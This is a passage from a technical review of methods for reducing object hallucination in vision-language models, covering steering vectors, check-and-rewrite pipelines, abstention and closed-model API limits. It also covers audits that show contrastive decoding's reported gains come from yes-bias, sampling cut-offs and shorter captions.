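When a VLM produces a token, its layers assign attention weights to the earlier tokens, including those that represent the image. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes. Wu and colleagues describe PAI as amplifying the weights on the image tokens and contrasting the model's scores with its scores from the text alone. If the image had 10 percent of the attention and a method doubled its weights, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1, the image's share would rise to about 18 percent.

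OPERA looks for a different warning sign during beam search, an attention pattern that tends to come before hallucinated words. It penalizes this pattern and goes back to choose other tokens. Both methods need the attention weights, which a service would not provide even if it returned every token's probability.

Reweighting can also make answers less informative. In Wu and colleagues' AMBER tests, the open model Shikra had a lower hallucination rate with PAI than with their own method, but PAI also cut the share of objects Shikra mentioned from 51.4 to 33.5 percent.

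Steering vectors need the same kind of access. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, build and apply one as follows:

1. They take questions that the model answers correctly, run each answer with the image and again with the image masked, and average the differences between the internal states. This gives a direction associated with using the image.
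2. With the image still masked, they average the difference between the states for incorrect and correct answers. This estimates the direction in which language expectations pull.
3. They remove from the direction in step 1 whatever lies along the one in step 2, and scale the result to length 1. This is the steering vector $v$.
4. At each new token they calculate a risk, $R = -\cos(h, v)$, where $h$ is the current internal state. The risk is high when the state points away from $v$.
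5. If $R$ is above a threshold, they add a multiple of $v$ to the state. They set the threshold so that about a fifth of the states behind correct answers exceed it.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 53 to 32 percent. A refinement that lowers the threshold when the model's confidence in the previous token is low reduced it to 29 percent and added about 2 percent to the running time.

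This procedure doesn't train the model, but an outsider with text-only access could not fully carry out any of its steps. The settings also need care, because in Alvi and colleagues' development tests, F1 was 88.64 when they steered at layer 30 but 72.40 at layer 31.

Even the right steering direction can vary by model. Wu and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL toward greater reliance on the image, and in some cases the models hallucinated more. The same vector could help one model when added and the other when subtracted. Their method therefore sets the sign separately for each model, and it reduced the share of captions with a hallucination by 25 to 38 percent on four open models. A researcher who recommends the method for a closed model can't tell the developer which sign to use.

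### Instructions and marks on the image

Users of a closed model can change anything they send it. The simplest change is to add an instruction, such as "Mention only objects you can see, and say so when you are unsure." Users can also edit the picture. For a question about a crowded kitchen, a user could crop the picture to the counter, or draw a numbered box around each object there, by hand or with an object detector, and then ask what is in box 4. To measure the effect of a change, the user sends the same questions with and without it and compares the answers.

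Such a result is harder to interpret, because rewording a request can change the length of the answers along with the hallucination rate, as it did in Li and colleagues' caption test. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, also notes that prompts are specific to their task and that slight changes in format can shift performance considerably. A good result for one instruction on one closed model may therefore be weak evidence of how a reworded instruction would perform.

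A user can also ask the model for a caption first and then have it use the caption to answer the question. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, observes that the reliability of this approach depends on the question. For example, a caption of a kitchen may well leave out the small object the user asks about.

### Woodpecker's check and rewrite

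Woodpecker corrects an answer after the model has finished it. Suppose a VLM has written "A woman with a red phone sits on a bench", and the picture has no bench. The correction has five stages:

1. A language model lists the main objects in the answer: woman, phone, bench.
2. It writes questions to check them, such as "Is there a bench?" and "What color is the phone?".
3. An object detector looks for each object in the picture, which settles whether it is there and how many there are. A separate VLM answers the questions about color and other attributes.
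4. Another model turns the questions and answers into statements, such as "There is no bench."
5. A language model rewrites the original answer to agree with the statements.

None of these stages uses the internals of the VLM that wrote the answer, so any user can apply Woodpecker to a closed model.

Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, re-implemented the procedure and tested it on an early open model, LLaVA v1 13B. On POPE's adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 62.2 to 80.4 percent. Their accuracy and recall figures also show where the gain came from:

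| POPE, adversarial questions | Without Woodpecker | With Woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers per 100 absent objects | 74 | 18 |
| "Yes" answers per 100 present objects | 98 | 79 |

LLaVA v1 had a strong yes-bias, and Woodpecker's check removed most of its false "yes" answers along with some correct ones. A current closed model probably gives far fewer false "yes" answers. If it already recognized 95 of every 100 present objects, a checker that overrode it and confirmed only 79 would make it worse. So although a user can run Woodpecker on a closed model, the open-model result may not predict how well it would work there.

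Part of the benefit on attribute questions may come from asking a better model. In this version, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 mini answered those questions and rewrote the text, and it is much newer than the target model, LLaVA v1. That part of the benefit would shrink or disappear if the target were as good as GPT-5.4 mini.

Woodpecker can also miss errors about objects' relative positions. When LLaVA wrongly placed a car to the left of a fire hydrant, Woodpecker left the error in because it had confirmed that both objects were present but had not checked their positions. Patil and colleagues added evidence about the relations between objects and used a stronger language model for the rewriting. The total score on four hallucination subtasks of the MME benchmark rose from 585 to 630 out of 800, and they report that the relational evidence contributed independently to this gain.

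Rewriting can change more than the errors. Huang compares two editors that corrected the same text passages with the same retrieved evidence. On one set of questions, the first editor added 12.9 points to a score for how well the evidence supported the text, but kept the original intent in only 16 percent of cases. The second added 8.0 points and kept the intent in 90 percent. Patil and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any edit of more than 50 characters. Rewriting also adds delay. Wu and colleagues estimate that such procedures take three to five model calls in a row for every answer.

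LURE rewrites answers with a trained reviser that relies on signals of the model's uncertainty. Patil and colleagues say LURE can't be applied to closed models.

### Self-checking and resampling

A user can have the model check itself instead of using the detector. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them separately so that the draft's wording has less influence, and then revises the draft. This is inexpensive and needs no other software. Its weakness is that the same vision encoder processes the same image again. Patil and colleagues expect a model that hallucinated to have the same trouble perceiving the image when it reviews its answer. Huang also cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that tried again without outside feedback sometimes repeated their errors or made new ones.

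Resampling means asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer, or letting a checker choose. This should help with errors that occur in only some attempts. But if nine out of ten attempts answer "four propellers" for a drone that has eight, a majority vote is even more likely than a single attempt to return the wrong answer.

### Declining when answers disagree

A user can also ask a question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and decline to answer if the answers disagree too much. To set the threshold for declining, the user needs a set of questions with known answers. A version called conformal abstention sets this threshold to keep a stated risk below a limit, provided new questions resemble that calibration set. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and doesn't apply to any single answer.

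Abstention makes error rates easy to misread, so Huang separates three quantities. $C$ is the share of questions that get an answer, $R_{sel}$ is the error rate among those answers, and $R_{joint}$ is the number of errors per question asked:

$$R_{joint} = C \cdot R_{sel}$$

Suppose a closed model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and an abstention rule declines 30 questions, 12 of which the model would have got wrong. The model then answers 70 questions and gets 8 wrong, so $C$ is 0.70, $R_{sel}$ is 11.4 percent and $R_{joint}$ is 8 percent. Both error rates are below the original 20 percent, but the user also loses 18 correct answers. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. A radiologist might accept it for a draft report, while someone sorting holiday photographs probably wouldn't.

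The rule can't catch errors that the model repeats. In *HumanSightBench*, all eight models failed some of the items in every run. They may not have given the same wrong answer each time, but where a model did, the rule would count its consistency as a sign of reliability.

Some abstention methods need more access than this. Contrastive decoding with abstention, which Huang describes, mixes the token scores from several prompts, including a request for the model to decline.

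### What OpenAI and Anthropic allowed in late 2026

Users of current flagship models have fewer options than much of the research assumes. The limits below come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* as of November 25, 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* as of December 4.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users set the temperature? | No | Yes | No, the guide tells them to omit it |
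| Can they get token probabilities? | No | Yes | Not among the settings listed |
| Can they turn reasoning off? | No | (Already off) | No |

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing tokens. The entries for Terra follow from OpenAI's rule that developers must remove the temperature and probability settings whenever reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in Terra, but not in Astra. OpenAI recommends Terra for visual reasoning, so it is a closed VLM on which an outsider could apparently try contrastive decoding on yes/no questions. The result would apply to Terra with reasoning off, whereas its default is medium reasoning.

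These limits can change within weeks. The October 22 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* did not list Terra. OpenAI has since added GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol with a separate migration guide, so the limits for GPT-6 may not apply to them.

Reasoning creates a further problem for contrastive decoding. The formula compares the scores for the original image with those for a noised image, after the same preceding text. A model that reasons before it answers will write different reasoning for each image, so the image would no longer be the only reason the scores for "yes" differ. Users can't fix this by writing the reasoning themselves. OpenAI gives developers its models' reasoning tokens in encrypted form, and Anthropic returns an error if a user supplies the beginning of Claude's answer.

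A user could work around this by contrasting finished answers. The user could ask the question 100 times with each image and put the frequency of "yes" answers for each into the formula. This needs only text output, but it differs from the method researchers tested on open models. It also takes 200 requests per question, and each frequency would still have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

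The missing temperature setting affects the simpler methods as well. Researchers often set an open model to always choose the most likely token, as Wu and colleagues did, so that random variation doesn't blur the comparison. On Astra or Fable 5.2, outsiders have to repeat each question and average the results. Resampling and abstention depend on how much the answers vary, and users can't raise that variation or hold it fixed. A threshold tuned on an open model at a known temperature would have to be retuned.

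Users can still edit images before sending them, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs. Shrinking an image could make small labels marked on it unreadable. According to OpenAI's October guide, GPT-5.6 at the "original" setting keeps an image's dimensions unless a side is longer than 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects images that remain too large.

Two of Anthropic's rules also affect methods that need only text. Fable 5.2 returns an error if someone edits earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them, so a program that corrects an answer mid-conversation must drop that reasoning or start a new conversation. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for the model unless it expressly authorizes an exception. Because PhysioNet forbids retention of its data, researchers ordinarily couldn't use its chest X-rays to test even a reworded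 prompt on Fable 5.2.

### "Training-free" and "model-agnostic"

A "training-free" mitigation method doesn't update the model's weights, but it may still require access that a closed model doesn't provide. Papers often describe such methods in ways that suggest they can be applied anywhere. Leng and colleagues call visual contrastive decoding training-free, but it needs token scores. Wu and colleagues call their steering method both training-free and "plug-and-play", but it needs the model's internal states. Woodpecker is also training-free, and it needs neither token scores nor internal states.

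A method that leaves the weights fixed may still need preparation on the model itself. Of the 44 such methods at the core of Huang's review, 12 need example data to estimate a direction, a threshold or some other setting. For a steering method, that means running the examples through the target model and reading its internal states.

"Model-agnostic" describes the range of models a method suits. Wang, Xu and colleagues define the term for methods used while a model generates text, as applicable to "most decoder-only transformers", the standard design for language models. A closed VLM may well have that design, in which case the company could run a model-agnostic method on its own machines. Users still could not run the method through a service that returns only text.

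### Where the research is concentrated

Huang's review, which covers literature up to November 2026, gives an idea of how much of the research users could apply. It sorts 116 works by what they act on:

| What the work acts on | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Internal states | 48 |
| Token scores | 23 |
| Input evidence | 11 |
| Claims in a draft | 5 |
| Decision to answer | 3 |
| Supporting studies (benchmarks, surveys and foundations) | 26 |

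Of the 90 works that aren't supporting studies, 71 (79 percent) act on internal states or token scores. Users of a closed model generally can't access either.

That share is probably too high for the field as a whole. Huang's selection emphasizes steering, and Huang warns that the counts describe the chosen works, not how common each approach is. The review also covers mostly text; only 21 of the works are mainly about vision and language, and the input group consists largely of methods that retrieve documents. On the other hand, the review's core leaves out training methods, and including them would add to the work that only developers can use. Even among the 44 core methods, which exclude general steering studies that did not test hallucination, 31 (70 percent) act on internal states or token scores.

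### When only the developer can check

Suppose a paper reports that a steering vector reduced hallucinations in three open models and adds that it would also help GPT-6 Astra. In practice, this is a recommendation to OpenAI, which could try the method and publish the result, try it and publish nothing, or never try it. Outsiders can't tell the last two apart. If developers mostly publish successes, the published results will also make such recommendations look better than they are.

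A failed trial might not settle the question either, because OpenAI could have steered at the wrong layer. The drop that Alvi and colleagues found between neighboring layers makes that plausible. If OpenAI had already adopted the method, Astra's ordinary hallucination rate, as measured by outsiders, would already reflect it, and the remaining benefit would be close to zero.

If the same paper predicted that a particular instruction or a Woodpecker-style check would reduce hallucinations in Astra, anyone with an account could test the prediction, including the authors. A forecast based on open models would be a poor substitute for that test.

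## Do reported gains on open models reflect less hallucination?

Results on open models can help predict how a method will work on a closed model only if the method reduced hallucination in the open ones. Scores can also improve for other reasons, such as the model answering "yes" more often on POPE or writing less detailed captions on CHAIR. Three audits from 2025 and 2026 looked for such explanations. Two examined contrastive decoding, and one compared six methods of several kinds.

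### More "yes" answers

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang ran visual contrastive decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The unmodified model answered "yes" too rarely on POPE's random questions about MSCOCO photographs and too often on POPE's adversarial questions about GQA images. Contrastive decoding added "yes" answers in both cases, so accuracy rose on the first set and fell on the second.

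| Percent | Accuracy | "Yes" overall | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, no method | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| MSCOCO random, contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA adversarial, no method | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA adversarial, contrastive decoding | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

The last two columns follow from the first two because half of POPE's questions are about present objects. A "yes" to an absent object is a hallucination, so the hallucination rate nearly quadrupled on the MSCOCO questions even though accuracy improved. Accuracy rose only because the method added more correct "yes" answers than hallucinated ones.

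A single question shows how this happens. Suppose someone asks whether a photograph contains a chair, and the logit for "yes" is 0.4 below the logit for "no", a margin of −0.4. Noise makes any chair harder to detect, so with the noised image the margin falls to −2.0. With $a = 1$, contrastive decoding doubles the first margin and subtracts the second:

$$2(-0.4) - (-2.0) = +1.2$$

The answer changes from "no" to "yes" as the probability of "yes" rises from 40 to 77 percent. The cut-off on improbable tokens doesn't prevent this, because "yes" was never improbable. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the photograph contains a chair, so the method corrects an omission if there is a chair and creates a hallucination if there isn't.

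The method relies on noise bringing out hallucinations, as Leng and colleagues found it did for common objects. But noise seems mostly to have hidden objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B. When Yin and colleagues gave the model only the noised images for the MSCOCO questions, its "yes" answers fell from 39.2 to 28.2 percent. Their figures imply that "yes" answers about absent objects fell too, from 2.1 to 1.5 percent. In another example, the model counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

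One small result doesn't fit this account. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports results on part of *MMVP*, a test built on pairs of images that are easy to confuse. LLaVA-1.5 already answered "yes" to 83 percent of the questions, and contrastive decoding raised that to 86 percent, yet accuracy went up from 57.4 to 60.7 percent. The percentages fit 122 questions, so the gain is four answers. On the same questions, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 63.9 to 52.5 percent.

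### Sham methods

Like a placebo, a sham method copies a side effect of the real method but leaves out the part that is supposed to reduce hallucination. Yin and colleagues built two. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. Neither gives the model better access to the image.

| Accuracy on random MSCOCO questions (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen-VL-7B |
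|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Sham: added instruction | 87.6 | 90.2 | 87.3 |
| Sham: "yes" when close | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 |

Changing close answers to "yes" beat contrastive decoding on all three models. On the adversarial GQA questions, where LLaVA-1.5-7B already said "yes" too often, this sham method lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 76.4 percent. Contrastive decoding also lowered accuracy there.

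Two methods can have similar scores without doing the same thing. Contrastive decoding might still target wrong answers better than the sham does, with other errors hiding the benefit. Checking this requires comparing its effects on wrong and right answers.

### Is the correction selective?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO photographs. The model answered "yes" to 3,710 of them, 3,453 correctly and 257 wrongly. For each of these answers, they measured how far the subtraction moved the margin between "yes" and "no". In the chair example, that shift is +1.6.

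They then ranked the answers by how strongly the method pushed against "yes". A useful correction would put the hallucinated answers at the top. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Visual contrastive decoding scored 0.523, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. It pushed 96.5 percent of the hallucinated answers further toward "yes". The average shift was +3.32 for hallucinated answers and +3.60 for correct ones.

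A result this close to chance could also come from an insensitive test. To check, Bendre and colleagues made an artificial correction from a simple classifier that uses the model's internal states to estimate whether the object is present. This correction scored 0.885 on the same test. They also calculated that the test would have detected a selective effect 24 times smaller than the average shift from contrastive decoding.

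Another of their controls replaces contrastive decoding's shift with the same number for every question. Adding 0.84 to every margin gave an accuracy of 86.86 percent, compared with 85.49 without any method and 85.04 with contrastive decoding. They picked 0.84 because it worked best on these questions, which gives it a small unfair advantage. Adding contrastive decoding's own average shift, 1.23, has no such advantage and still gave 86.48 percent. The variation in contrastive decoding's shift from question to question therefore made accuracy worse.

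This analysis covers one model and one benchmark. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly better signal from a somewhat different contrast, between each word's probability given the image and its probability with the image features set to zero. On 50 photographs, the gap between the two probabilities separated hallucinated words from other words with a score of 0.588 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, which is better than chance but would leave a great many errors in place.

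### The cut-off and the greedy baseline

Many papers on contrastive decoding use sampling (drawing each token at random) instead of greedy decoding, and compare the method with a baseline that also samples. The method's cut-off, which removes unlikely tokens, then changes the answers by itself. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model asked about a cell phone that isn't in the picture gives "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so sampling returns the wrong answer 8.8 percent of the time. The default cut-off here excludes anything below 9.1 percent, so the model always answers "no". Greedy decoding would also always answer "no", without the second pass that contrastive decoding requires.

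The cut-off alone, without any subtraction, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on random GQA questions from 83.8 to 85.4 percent, while full contrastive decoding reached 86.6. On adversarial questions, the cut-off raised accuracy from 75.1 to 76.3 percent, and full contrastive decoding reached 76.4. The cut-off therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain on random questions and almost all of it on adversarial ones.

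Bendre and colleagues made the comparison for captions, using three models and 500 MSCOCO photographs. Their table also includes self-introspective decoding (SID), a contrastive method that replaces the noised image with the parts of the image that receive the least attention.

| Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
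| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

A study of Qwen2.5-VL with only a sampling baseline would report that contrastive decoding reduced the hallucination rate by 2.4 points, but switching from sampling to greedy decoding reduces it by 8.4 points without extra computation. A closed model may not show a similar gain if its developer already uses settings close to greedy.

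Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers of the same average size and spread. With the cut-off still in place, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 51.4 percent of captions with random numbers and 57.2 percent with visual contrastive decoding. Random numbers did slightly better than the cut-off alone, probably by chance, since a rate near 50 percent measured on 500 captions has a standard error of about 2 points. For SID, the hallucination rate was 51.5 percent with the random version and 51.8 percent with the real one.

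### Contrastive methods with better evidence

The audits give little reason to expect visual contrastive decoding to help a closed model, but some related methods look better. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) accept the criticism of existing benchmarks and propose a test that avoids several of the problems. The model gets a photograph and a list of five objects, only one of which is in the photograph, and answers with a letter. A method therefore can't improve its score by favoring "yes" or shortening captions. They also read the scores before the cut-off applies, and check whether the subtraction raises the present object relative to the absent ones.

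On LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding pushed the wrong way for most of the 2,000 photographs and the right way for only 41.6 percent. SID pushed the right way for 74.7 percent, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) for 93.6 percent, and AvisC for 98.3 percent. ICD leaves the image alone and adds a misleading instruction in the second pass. AvisC contrasts the full image with a version that keeps only the parts receiving unusually high attention.

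| Correct choices (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 71.1 | 87.2 | 47.2 | 21.8 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 69.2 | 85.1 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| ICD | 77.5 | 87.7 | 41.7 | 12.8 |
| SID | 81.5 | 93.0 | 50.1 | 31.6 |
| AvisC | 83.1 | 91.0 | 71.3 | 39.8 |

ICD helped both LLaVA models and hurt both InstructBLIP models, so forecasting from a few open models is risky. On InstructBLIP-13B, its effect was in the right direction for only 5.6 percent of the photographs. Chen and colleagues added the misleading instruction at a different point in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA, but a developer adapting a method to a closed model would face similar choices.

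The accuracy gains for SID and AvisC are weaker evidence than the direction of the push, which doesn't depend on sampling. Chen and colleagues sampled the answers and give no greedy baseline for this comparison. A subtraction that widens the gaps between scores also makes sampling less random, which can raise accuracy by itself.

Their POPE results on LLaVA-1.5-7B show the same weakness. AvisC raised "yes" answers about present objects from 74.4 to 76.0 percent and lowered those about absent objects from 8.1 to 7.0 percent. A simple yes-bias can't produce both changes, so AvisC seems to favor real objects. But its accuracy was 84.5 percent, below the 85.5 percent that Bendre and colleagues got from greedy decoding alone on the same model and the same three kinds of MSCOCO question, so it is less clear that AvisC improves on greedy decoding.

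SID and AvisC use the model's attention weights, so only the developer of a closed model could run them on it. Visual contrastive decoding needs less access, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Fewer errors, fewer objects

Fazli and colleagues tested six methods on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Two methods used contrastive decoding, two adjusted attention and two edited internal states. For captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs, the team compared CHAIR$_s$ with recall, the share of annotated objects that the captions mention.

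Hallucination and recall tended to fall together. On LLaVA-NeXT, their correlation across methods was 0.73. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern risk suppression, meaning that a model makes fewer mistakes because it asserts less. The correlation is based on only seven points (six methods plus the unmodified model), so its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. It drops to 0.47 without visual contrastive decoding, which raised both hallucination and recall. However, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP, so the pattern doesn't depend on one model.

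A method that reduces hallucination partly by naming fewer objects can still be worth using. CEI, which edits internal states, produced the largest fall in CHAIR$_s$ on LLaVA-1.5. It reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 46.6 to 31.0 percent, but recall also fell, from 79.6 to 68.6 percent. Of every 100 objects the unmodified model named, about 15 were invented and 85 were real. If real mentions fell in proportion to recall, CEI removed about 12 of the real objects. Its CHAIR$_i$, the share of named objects that are invented, was 9.5 percent, which implies that it also removed about 7 of the invented ones. Dropping objects at random would have removed only about 2 invented objects along with those 12 real ones, so CEI was selective, but it still removed more real objects than invented ones.

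Some methods did better than that:

- CAAC, which adjusts attention, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 31.3 to 23.0 percent. The share of objects mentioned fell only from 48.7 to 48.3 percent.
- On LLaVA-NeXT's MSCOCO captions, CAAC and CEI kept recall within 0.2 points of the original. The hallucination rate fell from 33.0 to 30.0 percent with CAAC, a difference of 15 captions, and to 30.6 percent with CEI.
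- AFTER, which edits internal states, slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER and raised coverage to 51.4 percent. It had an advantage there, because Fazli and colleagues fitted part of it on AMBER data.

CAAC and CEI come from Fazli's own research group, so a replication by others would be worth having.

This study used greedy decoding for the unmodified models, unlike the papers that compare with sampling. But the code for AGLA, one of the attention methods, sampled tokens by default, so AGLA's scores may understate its effect when both it and the unmodified model use greedy decoding.

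### Matching the length of captions

CEI's omissions could be selective because hallucinations become more common as a caption goes on. Anything that makes captions end sooner therefore removes more invented objects than real ones. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) studies this tendency, and *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) links it to the growing distance between the new words and the image tokens.

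A test by Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, shows how much caption length alone can affect hallucination scores. They retrained 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention heads, the units that distribute attention within a layer, and lowered the scores of object words whenever those heads paid little attention to the image. They then captioned 400 photographs with different token limits.

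| Token limit | Unmodified: words | Unmodified: CHAIR$_s$ (%) | With method: words | With method: CHAIR$_s$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 21.5 |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5 | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

With a limit of 128 tokens, the method appears to lower the hallucination rate by 30 points. But the unmodified model's rate falls by 23 points when its limit drops to 64. At that limit it writes 49.5 words, fairly close to the 43.7 words that the method produces at 128, and their hallucination rates differ by 6.5 points, about a fifth of the apparent gain. Equal token limits don't produce equal lengths, and Sandhu and colleagues themselves call a comparison at matched length the most important missing control.

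The researchers included a good control, in which they trained 32 randomly chosen heads, spread over the same layers, in the same way as the selected heads. On a separate set of 200 photographs, 40 percent of captions still contained a hallucination after this training, compared with 10 percent after training the selected heads. The choice of heads clearly mattered, but this may be because the selected heads control how much the model says. In the main test, recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and captions lost half their words.

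*Less is More* (2024) makes a stricter comparison when testing a method that teaches models to stop earlier. One of its baselines cuts off the last part of every caption, and another penalizes length during decoding. Varying how much is cut gives a curve of hallucination against recall for the unmodified model. A method improves on truncation if its hallucination rate is below that curve at the same recall.

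Dividing by length is a rougher alternative. On LLaVA-1.5, Zhao, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 56.2 percent with beam search to 53.0 percent. Divided by caption length, they report these rates as 0.62 and 0.60 percent per word. Using the caption lengths in their main table, which they apparently counted another way, would give 0.55 and 0.56 percent, making their method slightly worse than beam search. The gain is too small to support a forecast because it depends on how one counts words.

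Captions matched for length can still differ in wording. Chen and colleagues added descriptive words, but no new objects, to the beginnings of 120 captions and let the model continue. In continuations of the same length, the share with a hallucinated object rose from 20.0 to 31.7 percent. A method that changes how many adjectives a model uses could therefore change its CHAIR$_s$ without changing how well the model recognizes objects.

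### Which gains survive, and on which models

Other methods have passed at least some of these checks in their developers' own tests. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) uses a greedy baseline for LLaVA-1.5-7B and reports that CHAIR$_s$ fell from 47.9 to 24.2 percent, with an object F1 score close to that of the best competing methods. *Concentric Causal Attention*, which changes how the model is trained, lowered CHAIR$_s$ by 3.2 points against greedy decoding, with recall at 80.3 percent. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its tests with greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. Accuracy on MMVP rose by more than 20 points with each, including from 30.3 to 54.3 percent with greedy decoding. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports gains on POPE and CHAIR that persist under greedy decoding.

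These results rule out random token choice as the whole explanation. But they don't include the sham controls that exposed problems with visual contrastive decoding, and the developers chose the settings, which may have made their methods look better. Fazli and colleagues, by contrast, kept each method's published settings even on models for which nobody had tuned them, so some methods may have looked worse than they would after tuning.

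Fazli and colleagues also checked whether the methods affected other abilities, using MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require the image. No method improved the average score on more than one of the three models. Most of the differences are too small to interpret, because each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The clearest harm was on InstructBLIP, where visual contrastive decoding lowered the average from 32.0 to 28.5 percent and CEI lowered it to 28.3. With four options per question, guessing would give 25 percent, so even the unmodified models had little ability to lose compared with a current closed model.

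The age and size of the models limit all of this evidence. Every audit used LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, and none tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Bendre and colleagues' caption tests used the newest models in the audits, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 from 2025, and greedy decoding beat the contrastive methods there too. *HIME* (2026) reports that its own method, which edits a model's weights, reduced hallucination in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The audits remove a reason to expect these methods to work on a much stronger model, but failure on LLaVA-1.5 doesn't show that they would fail there.

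### Controls for a proxy study

To support a claim about a closed model, a study that tests a method on open models needs a greedy decoding baseline, a sham method, a comparison at matched length and a measure of informativeness. It should also include a baseline with decoding settings like the closed model's, if those are known outside the developer. Otherwise, part of the gain may come from a change in sampling that the developer has already made or wouldn't want.

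The right sham depends on the method. For methods other than contrastive decoding and head selection, researchers could adapt the same idea:

| Method | Possible sham | What the sham keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | The method's average shift on every yes/no question, or random numbers in captions | Cut-off, size of the adjustment |
| Steering vector | A random direction of the same length, added at the same layer | Disturbance to the internal states |
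| Retraining selected heads | Random heads in the same layers | Amount of training, training examples |
| Preference optimization | Pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter but no more accurate | Pressure toward short answers |
| Check and rewrite | The same rewriting, with the detector's findings from a different image | Rewriting style, number of model calls |

The sham for preference optimization matters because the preferred and rejected answers often differ in length as well as accuracy. Sandhu and colleagues used short human captions as the preferred answers and the model's own hallucinated captions as the rejected ones. They note that this trains the model to be brief as well as accurate.

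For yes/no questions, the equivalent of reporting informativeness is reporting "yes" rates separately for present and absent objects. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to publish how many correct answers a method spoils. In *CONCOR*'s test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID corrected 288 wrong choices and spoiled 81 right ones, while AvisC corrected 255 and spoiled 15. Their accuracies differ by less than 2 points, but a developer worried about making a good model worse would clearly prefer AvisC.

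A gain that fails one of these controls may still carry over to closed models, but for a different reason from the one in the paper. If contrastive decoding works by adding "yes" answers, it should raise a closed model's accuracy where that model answers "yes" too rarely. An outsider can measure how often it does so with ordinary questions. However, an added instruction would also raise accuracy in those cases, and any user can test that directly. Similarly, someone who wants the benefit of shorter captions can ask the closed model for them.

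## What happened when one method was tested on both open and closed models?

The most direct way to check whether an effect carries over is to run the same method on open and closed models and compare the changes. Outsiders can do this only for methods that need just text and images, so the existing tests cover prompts, marks on pictures and multi-step questioning. They give no direct evidence about contrastive decoding or steering vectors. The closed models tested in 2024 and 2025 included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models have since replaced them. The newest closed models in two 2026 tests are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

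### A prompt that puts the image first

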